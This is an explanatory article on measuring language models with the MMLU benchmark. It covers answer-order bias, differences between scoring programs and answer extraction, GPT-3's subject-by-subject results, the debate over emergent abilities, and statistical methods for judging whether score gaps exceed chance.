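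*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Park and Lee, 2026) measured the effect of option order for 41 models on 12 benchmarks, including a set of five MMLU subjects. On the benchmarks with at least three options, a model's accuracy was on average 16.7 points higher when the correct answer was at its best letter than at its worst. More accurate models changed their answers less often when the options were reordered. The changes occurred mostly on questions where the model gave its top two options similar probabilities, which fits the suspicion that letter preference distorts scores most in a model's weak subjects.

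They also tried to reduce the effect by estimating a model's general preference for each letter and dividing it out. This narrowed the 16.7-point range to 9.6 points but left the number of questions whose answers changed with the order of the options almost the same. A second method was to ask each question with the options in normal and reversed order and multiply the two probabilities for each option. This narrowed the range to 8.2 points and raised accuracy by 2.8 points. But some of the added consistency was in wrong answers, as the share of questions on which the model gave the same wrong answer in every order rose by 6.2 points.

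Recent large models still change some of their answers when the answer options are reordered, though their average scores hardly move. Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, reversed the options of 1,700 questions from two harder tests. With the options reversed, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol got 62 questions right that it had previously got wrong, and 56 wrong that it had previously got right, for a net gain of six. Some of these changes would have happened without any reordering, because a model's answers can vary from run to run.

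Accuracy doesn't measure how stable a model's answers are when the answer options are reordered. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026), a paper on four models, found that a two-stage prompt made a GPT model's MMLU answers more stable without significantly changing its accuracy. It recommends publishing the accuracy score together with the share of answers that change with the order.

### Three programs, three scores

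In 2023, users of a public ranking of open models noticed that Meta's LLaMA scored much lower on MMLU there than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face, the company behind the ranking, investigated. Its article *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compares three programs for running the test: the original code, Stanford's HELM, and the January 2023 version of the Evaluation Harness from EleutherAI, a non-profit research lab.

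| Program | What counts as the model's answer | LLaMA-65B | Falcon-40B | GPT-NeoX-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | The most probable of the four letters | 63.6% | 55.8% | 26.2% |
| HELM | The most probable of all tokens | 63.7% | 57.1% | 25.6% |
| Harness | The most probable of the four full answers, letter and text together | 48.8% | 52.7% | 33.3% |

HELM's rule is stricter than the original one. Under it, the model would have lost the mark on the earlier question, which was asked without solved examples, because "76" was more probable than B. This seems to happen rarely when the prompt includes five solved examples, and the two programs gave similar scores.

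The Harness lowered LLaMA-65B's score by 15 points, which put it behind Falcon-40B, and raised GPT-NeoX-20B's from near chance to 33.3%. Robinson and colleagues had found a similar pattern with GPT-3 and Codex. Models that are good at symbol binding, or matching each answer to its letter, do better when the letter is scored, while scoring the text helps models that are bad at it. The prompt may also have contributed to the differences, since the Harness left out the line naming the subject and added the word "Choices:". Contributors later changed the Harness to work like the original code.

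Differences between programs can also change how models rank. In *When Benchmarks are Targets*, Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues found that small changes, such as reordering the options or selecting the answer differently, moved models by up to eight places on benchmarks like MMLU.

Developers sometimes report higher scores than their models get with standard prompts. Mai and Liang (2024), in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, retested 25 models with such prompts. Eighteen scored within two points of the developer's figure. The other seven scored lower, including GPT-4 (82.4% instead of 86.4%) and Claude 2.1 (73.5% instead of 78.5%). Mai and Liang also criticise Google's comparison of Gemini Ultra's 90.04%, which was reached with a special method that included written reasoning, with GPT-4's ordinary five-shot score. Gemini Ultra scored 83.7% when tested in the ordinary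 way.

### Extracting the answer from written text

Evaluators now often let the model write a reply and have a program find the answer in it. EvalScope's template includes instructions to think step by step and to finish with a line that contains "ANSWER:" and a letter. The model can then write out intermediate steps, which matters in subjects with calculations. These scores therefore measure something different from GPT-3's, which depended on a single token.

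Mai and Liang switched to written letters because many companies don't give outsiders access to token probabilities. Scoring letters by their token probabilities can also go wrong with models trained for conversation. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives the example of a reply that begins "A possible answer could be C", where the first token is A but the answer is C.

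Extraction programs usually search for a fixed pattern, such as "the answer is" followed by a letter, and use a fallback when a reply doesn't contain it. The standard program for MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with up to ten options, falls back on the last single capital letter from A to J, which could be the article "A" or the pronoun "I". This hardly matters for most models, because *ABCD* (2026) found the expected pattern in over 95% of their replies. For two DeepSeek models, however, it found the pattern in only about 70% to 80% of replies.

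A reply with no readable answer normally counts as wrong. In *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026), this applied to 1.5% of 345,600 replies to translated MMLU questions, and to at most 4.2% for any one model. Errors of this size have little effect on an average but can reverse the ranking of two models with similar scores.

Much larger errors can occur when the program does find an answer. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) asked 36 models to end their replies with "Final answer:" and compared pattern matching with the judgement of a large language model that had agreed with human markers 97.5% of the time. On MMLU, pattern matching gave the right mark for only 88.1% of replies. Across six multiple-choice tests, it lowered Qwen-3 32B's score by 23.8 points but barely affected Gemma-3 27B's.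 Only 0.5 of those points came from replies in which the program found no answer. The rest came from answers that it found but failed to match with the key, perhaps because they contained more than the letter.

Using a language model to mark answers avoids many of these errors, but it can be too lenient. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* tried this on its translated MMLU questions, but went back to matching letters after people checked the marking and found that the model had accepted too many wrong answers.

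Some extraction failures are obvious from the score. Inspect Evals, a collection of tests for the UK government's evaluation software, lists results for 200 MMLU questions where the whole reply had to be "ANSWER:" and a letter. GPT-5.1 scored 84%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 36%, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0% before the run timed out. Blind guessing would have scored about 25%. According to the documentation, Gemini discussed the problems instead of answering directly, and the program marked every reply wrong. Claude's 36% probably has a similar cause, since Claude 3 Opus, a much older model, scored 84.6% in Mai and Liang's test.

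### What a report of MMLU scores must state

A score can be interpreted only alongside the settings that produced it. The table lists the settings for GPT-3's 43.9% and GPT-5.1's 84%, using the default values in Inspect Evals for GPT-5.1.

| Setting | GPT-3, few-shot | GPT-5.1, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Davinci, 175 billion parameters | gpt-5.1-2025-11-13 |
| Questions | The whole test set | 200 from the test set |
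| Solved examples | Up to five, fixed for each subject | None |
| Instruction | Names the subject | Gives the required answer format |
| Written reasoning | No | No |
| Maximum reply | One token | 16 tokens |
| Model's answer | The most probable of the four letters | The letter in the written reply |
| Unreadable replies | Impossible | Marked wrong |

A report should also state the order of the options, how many times the model answered each question, and whether the average is over questions or over subjects. If a program extracted the answers, readers need its rules and the number of replies it could not read for each model and subject. Even a full list of settings can omit an important detail, such as the fact that the Harness prompt lacks the subject line. Mai and Liang therefore publish every prompt and every reply, so anyone who doubts a score can look up the questions used to calculate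 it.

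## What GPT-3 scored, subject by subject

The largest GPT-3 model answered 43.9% of MMLU's test questions correctly with up to five solved examples in the prompt. Hendrycks and colleagues also reported an average for each subject group. The right-hand column shows the scores after the earlier correction for blind guessing.

| Subject group | Accuracy | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Social sciences | 50.4% | 34% |
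| Other | 48.8% | 32% |
| Humanities | 40.8% | 21% |
| STEM | 36.7% | 16% |
| **All** | **43.9%** | **25%** |

If the correction is roughly right, GPT-3 had the answer to a social science question about twice as often as to a STEM question, a bigger difference than the raw scores suggest.

Without solved examples, GPT-3 averaged 37.7%, and its accuracy rose with each increase in the number of examples. After correction for guessing, the examples raised its score from 17% to 25%, or by about half, though Hendrycks and colleagues describe the score without examples as only somewhat lower. Most of the gain probably came from showing GPT-3 the format.

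Newer models need the examples less on MMLU. In *Models Know Models Best* (2026), Meta's Llama-3.1-8B scored 64.7% with no examples and 66.8% with five. But on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a short description, the same model with letter scoring got 25.2% with no examples, which is chance level, and 50.9% with one.

### Strong and weak subjects

Hendrycks and colleagues published GPT-3's subject scores as a bar chart and gave exact values for only a few. The table uses the values from Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, who list all 57 in an appendix to the LLaMA paper. Where both papers give an exact value, the two differ by at most 0.6 points.

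| GPT-3's score | Subjects |
|---|---|
| 60% or more | US Foreign Policy 69, High School Psychology 61, Marketing 60, Miscellaneous 60 |
| 50% to 59% | High School Geography 58, High School Government and Politics 58, Computer Security 57, Management 56, High School World History 56, International Law 55.5, Jurisprudence 55, World Religions 55, High School European History 54, Human Sexuality 54, High School US History 53, Prehistory 53, Sociology 53, Security Studies 52, Philosophy 51, Electrical Engineering 50, Human Aging 50 |
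| 40% to 49% | Astronomy 49, Anatomy 48, Clinical Knowledge 48, College Medicine 48, High School Biology 48, Logical Fallacies 48, Public Relations 48, Nutrition 47, Business Ethics 46, College Computer Science 46, Virology 46, College Biology 45, Moral Disputes 44.5, Professional Psychology 44.5, High School Microeconomics 42, High School Macroeconomics 40.5, Medical Genetics 40 |
| 30% to 39% | High School Computer Science 39, Global Facts 37, Conceptual Physics 36.5, Professional Medicine 36, College Mathematics 34.5, Professional Law 34.5, Econometrics 33, High School Chemistry 33, Professional Accounting 33, Machine Learning 31, High School Statistics 30.5, Abstract Algebra 30, Elementary Mathematics 30 |
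| Under 30% | Formal Logic 29, College Physics 28, High School Mathematics 28, High School Physics 28, College Chemistry 26, Moral Scenarios 26 |

Many subjects next to each other in the table have scores too close to rank, because some of the scores come from only 100 questions. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is much too large to be due to the small number of questions.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe nine of the ten lowest-scoring subjects as STEM subjects that emphasise mathematics or calculation. In the LLaMA paper's table, the ten lowest include two humanities subjects, Moral Scenarios and Formal Logic, so the count of nine is correct only if Formal Logic is treated as mathematics. That seems fair, since its questions are about strings of logical symbols.

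GPT-3 also scored low on subjects outside STEM that involve calculation. Its Econometrics score is 18 points below the average for social science subjects, and its Professional Accounting score is 23 points below its Management score. Within STEM, GPT-3 did best in Computer Security and fairly well in Astronomy and Anatomy, where many questions test knowledge of facts. Whether a subject's questions require working something out therefore predicts GPT-3's score better than the subject's group does.

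Professional Law and Moral Scenarios don't fit this pattern, since both are verbal. Hendrycks and colleagues found these two scores especially worrying because they think future AI systems will need to understand law and ethics well. But GPT-3 wasn't uniformly bad at either. It scored 18.5 points higher on Moral Disputes, which covers topics such as the death penalty and freedom of speech, than on Moral Scenarios, and the gap between Jurisprudence and Professional Law was slightly wider.

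### Breadth without mastery

Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that GPT-3 had unusual breadth but had mastered no subject. In the table, GPT-3 scored at least 40% in 38 of the 57 subjects, a range that few people could match, but it missed almost a third of the questions in its best subject. A human expert usually excels in one field and would be close to guessing in many others.

"Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding" says that GPT-3 learned subjects in a different order from the one in which they are usually taught. GPT-3 scored 47.4% in College Medicine and 35.0% in College Mathematics, but only 29.9% in Elementary Mathematics. The paper suggests that it may have picked up facts more readily than procedures.

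The comparison with medicine is convincing because the gap is large, at 17 points. The comparison within mathematics is much weaker. College Mathematics has only 100 test questions, so its lead is about five questions, and both scores are close to chance. The two sets also test different things. In one College Mathematics example, the test-taker has to pick which of three statements about a matrix must be true, and it is sometimes possible to rule out options in such a question without calculating anything.

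"Order" is also imprecise here, because Hendrycks and colleagues tested the model only after training had finished, so their scores don't show what it learned first.

Other topics that MMLU covers at two levels give a mixed picture:

| Topic | High School | College or Professional |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 61% | 44.5% |
| Biology | 48% | 45% |
| Computer science | 39% | 46% |
| Chemistry | 33% | 26% |
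| Physics | 28% | 28% |

In psychology, GPT-3 scored much lower on the harder exam, as a student would. In the sciences, its scores depended less on the level of the exam than on the topic. For example, it scored 17 points higher on college biology than on high-school physics.

### UnifiedQA and the effect of training

UnifiedQA had a higher average than GPT-3 in the original paper. It scored 48.9% with 11 billion parameters, a sixteenth as many as GPT-3. Its developers had fine-tuned it from T5 on existing question-answering datasets, and Hendrycks and colleagues did not train it further for MMLU. UnifiedQA's best subject was Marketing, where it scored 82.5% and GPT-3 scored about 60%.

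| Subject group | GPT-3 | UnifiedQA |
|---|---|---|
| Social sciences | 50.4% | 56.6% |
| Other | 48.8% | 54.6% |
| Humanities | 40.8% | 45.6% |
| STEM | 36.7% | 40.2% |
| **All** | **43.9%** | **48.9%** |

Smaller versions of UnifiedQA also did well for their size. The version with 3 billion parameters scored 43.7%, about the same as a GPT-3 model nearly 60 times as large. The version with 60 million scored 29.3%, a little above chance.

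Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that size is key to a high score but that fine-tuning also helps. The comparison can't show how much each contributes, because UnifiedQA and GPT-3 also differ in architecture and pretraining text. They were scored differently too. UnifiedQA wrote out an answer, and the evaluators chose the option that shared the most tokens with it. UnifiedQA therefore didn't need symbol binding (linking each option to its letter), which GPT-3 was bad at, although UnifiedQA's score was sensitive to small changes in question formatting.

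Fine-tuning alone doesn't produce a good score. Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned three older models on UnifiedQA's training data together with MMLU's own development and validation questions. GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 32.4%, RoBERTa 27.9% and ALBERT 27.1%. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that UnifiedQA did better because T5, the model it is built on, had learned from more text.

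Extra training in one subject helped only a little. RoBERTa scored 32.8% in Professional Law after fine-tuning on about 2,000 additional law questions, and 36.1% with further pretraining beforehand on 1.6 million summaries of legal cases. The second score is slightly higher than the 34.5% of GPT-3, a far larger model, but still poor after so much specialised training.

The leaderboard that Hendrycks and colleagues kept with the test's code allows a closer comparison because it includes fine-tuned versions of GPT-3. Fine-tuning raised the 175-billion-parameter model's score from 43.9% to 53.9%. A fine-tuned version with 6.7 billion parameters scored 43.2%, nearly matching the model 26 times its size without fine-tuning. The leaderboard doesn't list the training data, so some of the gain could come from new knowledge.

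Comparing two later DeepMind models separates the effect of size from that of the amount of training text. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) introduced Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters, scored 60.0% and beat GPT-3 in 55 of the 57 subjects. Four months later, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) introduced Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and scored 67.6%. Training each model took about the same amount of computation. Since computation is roughly proportional to model size times the number of training tokens, Chinchilla must have trained on about four times as much text as Gopher. Chinchilla passed 90% in four subjects, including US Foreign Policy, but did worse than Gopher in College Mathematics, Econometrics, Moral Scenarios and Formal Logic.

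GPT-3, both of its fine-tuned versions, UnifiedQA, Gopher and Chinchilla all scored highest in the social sciences, followed by "other", the humanities and STEM. This order therefore probably depends more on MMLU's questions and on what models of this period could learn from text than on anything specific to GPT-3.

### The three smaller GPT-3 models

OpenAI offered outside users four sizes of GPT-3, named Ada, Babbage, Curie and Davinci. Only Davinci, the largest, did clearly better than chance on MMLU.

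| Model | Size assumed by Hendrycks and colleagues | EleutherAI's estimate | MMLU, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 2.7 billion | 0.35 billion | 25.9% |
| Babbage | 6.7 billion | 1.3 billion | 24.9% |
| Curie | 13 billion | 6.7 billion | 26.0% |
| Davinci | 175 billion | 175 billion | 43.9% |

OpenAI had not said how large these models were. EleutherAI estimated their sizes by comparing their scores on four tests with those the original GPT-3 paper reports for each model size. On HellaSwag, for example, Ada scored 43.4%, close to the paper's 43.6% for the model with 350 million parameters and well below its 62.8% for the one with 2.7 billion. The other tests gave similar results, and EleutherAI called the match suggestive but not ironclad.

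The smaller sizes make the chance-level scores less surprising, but they also widen the gap between Davinci and the next largest model. Davinci was 13 times as large on the original figures and 26 times as large on EleutherAI's. With no model in between, the results can't show whether accuracy jumped at a certain size or rose steadily over the whole range.

The averages for the small models also hide some odd results. Ada scored 30.9% in the social sciences and Babbage 21.6%. Random guessing on some 3,000 questions would rarely give a score that far from 25%. One possible cause is that each model favoured a particular answer letter, which was correct unusually often or rarely in that group.

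### Whether the metric created the jump

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) counts MMLU among the abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack. It calls these abilities emergent because nobody could predict them by extrapolating from the smaller models. In the GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla families, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing on MMLU, while those with 70 to 280 billion did much better. Wei and colleagues thought that answering questions across so many subjects might require a model above a certain size, and that better training data could lower that threshold.

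If they are right, a developer could train a larger model and find that it has abilities nobody planned for. Researchers have argued ever since about whether the jumps are real, and *Agentic Large Language Models*, from October 2026, still describes their suddenness as contested.

The best-known objection comes from Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). They argue that models improve smoothly and that the scoring makes the improvement look sudden. Suppose a model must add two numbers whose sum has five digits, and it gets credit only if every digit is right. If its accuracy on each digit rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, its score rises from 3% (0.5⁵) to 33% (0.8⁵) to 77% (0.95⁵). When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 models partial credit for arithmetic, the jumps disappeared. They also found that over 92% of the claimed emergent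 abilities in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under just two metrics, multiple-choice accuracy and exact match with the correct answer.

Schaeffer and colleagues didn't test MMLU, and the arithmetic argument doesn't carry over to it, because an MMLU answer is a single letter. What could matter is that a question counts as right only if the correct letter is the most probable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this kind of scoring as

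*A* = P(*Z* > *τ*),

where *Z* is an underlying score that changes smoothly as models grow, *τ* is a threshold, and *A* is the published accuracy. For MMLU, *Z* could be the correct letter's lead over its closest rival, with a threshold of zero. If the lead moves from −0.01 to 0.01, the answer goes from wrong to right.

This explains a jump on one question more easily than a jump in the average over 14,000 questions. If questions cross the threshold at different model sizes, the average will rise gradually. It will jump only if many questions cross at about the same size. A strong preference for particular answer letters could cause that by keeping the model from choosing the correct answer to many questions until its knowledge outweighed the preference.

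Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested the metric explanation on MMLU in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models of different sizes on the same mix of text and compared them by pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. MMLU accuracy stayed at about 25% until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. The threshold was the same for models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, so a small model could reach it with enough training.

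They then replaced accuracy with the probability the model gave to the correct answer, which changes smoothly, and the threshold was still there. It also appeared in the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between a model's probabilities and the truth (1 for the correct option, 0 for the others), so lower is better. Unlike the other two measures, the Brier score had already improved somewhat before the threshold.

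Schaeffer and colleagues used the Brier score, where lower is better, to show that jumps on BIG-Bench disappear, but this score can improve without any gain in knowledge. A model that always gives 100% probability to a randomly chosen letter scores 0 a quarter of the time and 2 otherwise, an average of 1.5. If it gives each of the four letters 25% instead, it scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75, half as much, though it is still guessing.

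*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) also objects to the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to search BIG-Bench for jumps. The formula divides a model family's total improvement by the typical size of a step. Scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% give (90 − 5)/10 = 8.5, which is too low to count as emergent, even though the last step is a jump of 70 points. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that small models trained to add numbers still fell into distinct clusters of good and bad performers under a continuous metric, depending on the random settings at the start of training. So some jumps are more than a scoring effect, though adding numbers is very different from answering exam questions.

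Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues later found that a smooth metric isn't enough to make multiple-choice results predictable. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), they tested five families of models on 12 benchmarks, treating each MMLU subject separately, and measured how closely the results on each question tracked the computation used in training. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when they used only the probability of the correct answer. When they divided this by the total probability of all the options, the share fell to 40%. Accuracy was even less predictable, and the Brier score was hardly better.

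Accuracy is hard to predict because a developer would have to predict the probabilities of the wrong options as well as that of the correct one. As a model improves, the probability of the correct answer might double from 0.02 to 0.04, but if the probability of a tempting wrong answer meanwhile rises from 0.01 to 0.05, the model switches from right to wrong. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns.

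### Whether the format created the jump

Du and colleagues changed the metric but kept the multiple-choice format, so their threshold could be the point at which a model learns to answer with letters. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *OLMES*, found such a point when they tested OLMo-7B-0424, an open model, on MMLU's validation questions at intervals during its training. With letter scoring, the model stayed at chance until it had processed about 400 billion tokens, then improved quickly. With cloze scoring, which doesn't use letters, it was above chance well before that. The questions were the same, so the model must have learned some of the answers while its letter score was still at chance.

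Wiegreffe and colleagues found a similar turning point when they gave their questions that contain the answers to versions of an Olmo model saved during training. This let them narrow down when the model learned to answer with a letter.

The smaller GPT-3 models may never have reached that point. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, fewer than OLMo needed, though the number surely varies between models. Pythia-6.7B is a useful stand-in for Curie because it is an open model of about the same size, also trained on 300 billion tokens. In tests by Gu and colleagues, it scored 37.7% on MMLU with cloze scoring, and Pythia-1B scored 31.1%. Weak models like these usually score near chance with letters. Some of the cloze score may come from a preference for natural-sounding text, but that probably doesn't explain all of a 12-point lead over chance.

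Models also don't learn the format at a fixed size. StableLM2-1.6B, which is smaller than Curie on either estimate, scored 40.4% with letters.

Du and colleagues favour a different explanation for their threshold. They suspect that MMLU's questions are harder than those in RACE, a reading test with a similar multiple-choice format, because their models improved on RACE from the start. Difficulty probably matters, since a RACE question comes with a passage that contains the answer. But it can't be the whole explanation, because OLMo did better than chance on MMLU's questions once it no longer had to choose a letter.

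*From Approximation to Emergence* suggests checking whether a claimed jump remains when the metric or prompt changes and when the questions are split into smaller groups. The MMLU jump remained when Du and colleagues changed the metric, but the OLMo results suggest that much of it depends on the prompt format. The jump also varies by subject. Davinci scored 44 points above chance in US Foreign Policy and one point above chance in College Chemistry. In the Gopher family, a larger model did better in nearly every subject, but size appeared to hurt in Abstract Algebra and High School Mathematics.

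Most likely, the models' knowledge grew fairly steadily with size and training, while their ability to express it by choosing an answer letter developed later and more abruptly. The 25% scores of Ada, Babbage and Curie are therefore poor evidence that those models had learned no history or law.

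## Deciding whether a gap between subjects is larger than chance

GPT-3 answered 26% of the 100 College Chemistry questions correctly. On another 100 questions of the same kind, it would probably have scored a few points higher or lower. An evaluator has to know how large this variation is before treating a gap between two subjects as a difference in ability.

### The standard error of a subject score

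Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a test's questions as a random draw from an unlimited pool of similar ones. The evaluator wants the model's accuracy on the whole pool but sees only its score on the draw. The standard error is the typical distance between the two. For a score *p*, written as a fraction, on *n* questions, it is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors above and below the score. If evaluators repeated the test with many new sets of questions, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the model's accuracy on the pool.

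| Subject | Questions | GPT-3's score | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Foreign Policy | 100 | 69% | 4.6 points | 59.9% to 78.1% |
| College Medicine | 173 | 47.4% | 3.8 points | 40.0% to 54.8% |
| College Mathematics | 100 | 35.0% | 4.8 points | 25.7% to 44.3% |
| Professional Law | 1,534 | 34.5% | 1.2 points | 32.1% to 36.9% |
| Elementary Mathematics | 378 | 29.9% | 2.4 points | 25.3% to 34.5% |
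| Moral Scenarios | 895 | 26.0% | 1.5 points | 23.1% to 28.9% |
| College Chemistry | 100 | 26% | 4.4 points | 17.4% to 34.6% |

A blind guesser's score on 100 questions has a standard error of √(0.25 × 0.75/100), or 4.3 points. Such a guesser would get 26 or more right about 45% of the time, so GPT-3's chemistry score of 26% is no evidence that the model knew any chemistry. The score doesn't rule out some knowledge either, because its 95% interval reaches almost 35%. The score in US Foreign Policy is ten standard errors above chance.

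GPT-3 scored 34.5% on the 1,534 Professional Law questions, which is more than eight standard errors above chance, so it was bad at the subject but wasn't just guessing. In Moral Scenarios, its score can't be distinguished from chance, even with 895 questions. Hendrycks and colleagues describe its accuracy in both law and morality as near-random.

### Testing two of the paper's comparisons

For two subjects with different questions, the standard error of the gap is

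√(SE₁² + SE₂²).

Hendrycks and colleagues based their claim that GPT-3 learns in an unusual order on two comparisons with Elementary Mathematics. The number of questions in each subject, which *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability* (2025) also lists, is enough to test both comparisons.

GPT-3 scored 5.1 points higher on College Mathematics than on Elementary Mathematics. The gap has a standard error of 5.3 points and a 95% interval from −5.3 to 15.5 points. Even if GPT-3 were equally good at both subjects, chance would produce a gap at least this large about a third of the time, so the scores aren't enough to conclude that it was better at college mathematics.

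College Medicine leads by 17.5 points, with a standard error of 4.5 and a 95% interval from 8.7 to 26.3. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about once in 10,000 tries.

Two subjects with 100 questions each and scores near 50% must differ by about 14 points to pass this test. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) uses at most 50 questions per subject and advises readers not to interpret gaps smaller than about 10 to 15 points. This is good practice but perhaps a little lenient, because with 50 questions per subject and scores near 80%, the formula requires a gap of about 16 points.

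### The luckiest of 57 subjects

A 95% interval is meant for one comparison, but MMLU allows many. Suppose someone guesses at random on 57 subjects of 100 questions each. Their average score would be about 25%, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points per subject. The highest of 57 normally distributed results lies, on average, about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, so the guesser's best subject would score about 25 + 2.3 × 4.3 = 35%, and their worst about 15%. GPT-3's 35% in College Mathematics looks better than chance on its own, but a guesser could expect to score about that in their best subject.

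Chance alone does not explain the overall spread of GPT-3's scores. Its 57 subject scores have a standard deviation of about 10.8 points. If it had the same true accuracy in every subject, chance would produce a standard deviation of at most 5 points, since every subject has at least 100 questions. But differences picked out after seeing the scores, whether for single subjects or pairs, may still be due to chance. There are 57 × 56/2 = 1,596 pairs, and if no two subjects really differed, about 80 pairs would still show a statistically significant difference at the 5% level.

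The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. When each of the 57 subjects is compared with chance, the interval widens from 1.96 to about 3.3 standard errors, and the model needs 40% instead of 34% on a 100-question subject to count as better than guessing. Neither College Mathematics nor Elementary Mathematics passes this stricter test. For comparisons among all 1,596 pairs of subjects, the limit is about 4.2 standard errors, and College Medicine's lead over Elementary Mathematics, at 3.9, falls just short. This limit is right for someone who searched all the scores for a striking pair, but too strict if the plan from the start was to compare medicine with arithmetic.

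Pooling similar subjects gives a clearer answer. GPT-3 correctly answered about 48% of the 573 questions in College Medicine, Clinical Knowledge and Anatomy, and about 30% of the 848 questions in the four mathematics subjects (Elementary, High School and College Mathematics, and Abstract Algebra). The gap is still about 18 points, but its standard error falls to 2.6, so it remains significant under even the strictest correction. Pooling makes sense when models that do well in one subject tend to do well in the others, as *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) reports for college and high-school chemistry. Pooling also hides differences between subjects, and the result depends on which ones are included. Adding Professional Medicine, a harder exam on which GPT-3 scored 36%, would have lowered the medical figure.

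Another remedy is to pull each score toward the average, and to pull uncertain scores further. The adjusted score is

*w* × score + (1 − *w*) × average, with *w* = *A*/(*A* + SE²),

where *A* is the variance of the model's true accuracies across subjects. For GPT-3, *A* is about 100 (a standard deviation of 10 points) after subtracting the variance that chance adds. US Foreign Policy then falls from 69% to about 65%, and College Chemistry rises from 26% to about 29%. Elementary Mathematics, with more questions, moves by less than a point.

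In *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (2024), Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues tested a more elaborate version that pulls each score toward a prediction from related topics. They drew small samples from MMLU and other datasets, with as few as ten questions on some topics, and compared the estimates with the models' accuracy on all the questions. Averaged over the datasets, the squared error was about 30% lower than for raw scores. The gain should be smaller for complete MMLU subjects, which have at least 100 questions. The method also makes a model's worst subjects look less bad, which is a drawback for anyone looking for blind spots.

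### Errors that the formula leaves out

The usual confidence interval relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, checked these intervals by simulating tests of 3 to 100 questions for models whose true accuracy they knew. At 100 questions, the "95%" intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The researchers add that when a benchmark's parts differ, an evaluator can't rely on its large total size and should treat each part as a small test of its own.

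They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which contains every true accuracy that would make the observed score unsurprising:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

For GPT-3 in College Chemistry, Wilson's interval runs from 18.4% to 35.4%, about a point higher than the usual interval. The choice of interval matters more for strong models. If a model gets 98 of 100 questions right, the usual interval extends past 100%, while Wilson's runs from 93.0% to 99.4%. If it gets all 100 right, the usual interval has zero width, as if the score were certain.

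Treating related questions as independent makes the standard error too small. When several questions share a passage, a model that misreads it may get them all wrong, so they provide less information than the same number of independent questions. Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error on one reading test. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) point out that questions within an MMLU subject share sources, authors and format. They put the effective sample size for the whole test closer to 57, the number of subjects, than to 14,042, the number of questions. GPT-3's average of 43.9% has a standard error of 0.4 points if every question is independent, and about 1.4 points if the subjects are treated as the sample.

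The formula also ignores the choice of solved examples in the prompt. Each subject had one fixed set, so GPT-3's results can't show how much a different set would have changed the score. If each subject's score varied with the choice of examples by a standard deviation of *s* points, the squared standard error of a gap would grow by 2*s*². College Medicine's lead over Elementary Mathematics would fail the ordinary test once *s* exceeded about 5.5 points. That would be a large effect, but it is possible given how sensitive GPT-3 is to format.

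Newer data make it possible to measure at least part of this variation. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) uses results from 15 models on all 57 subjects under 100 variations of the prompt. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. If GPT-3's standard errors were 50% too small, the true ones would be twice as large, and College Medicine's lead would be on the borderline of statistical significance.

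### Comparing two models on the same questions

Evaluators can compare two models more precisely than two subjects, because both models answer the same questions. Invented results for 100 questions show why this helps:

| | Model B right | Model B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Model A right** | 56 | 14 |
| **Model A wrong** | 4 | 26 |

Model A scores 70% and Model B 60%. If the two had answered separate sets of questions, the 10-point gap would have a standard error of 6.7 points and an interval from −3.1 to 23.1. But they agree on 82 questions, and only the other 18 can favour either model. If A alone is right on *b* questions and B alone on *c*, the standard error is

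√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*)/*n*,

which here is 4.1 points. The interval is now 1.9 to 18.1, so the lead is probably real. Miller calls the gain free, since models tend to find the same questions hard.

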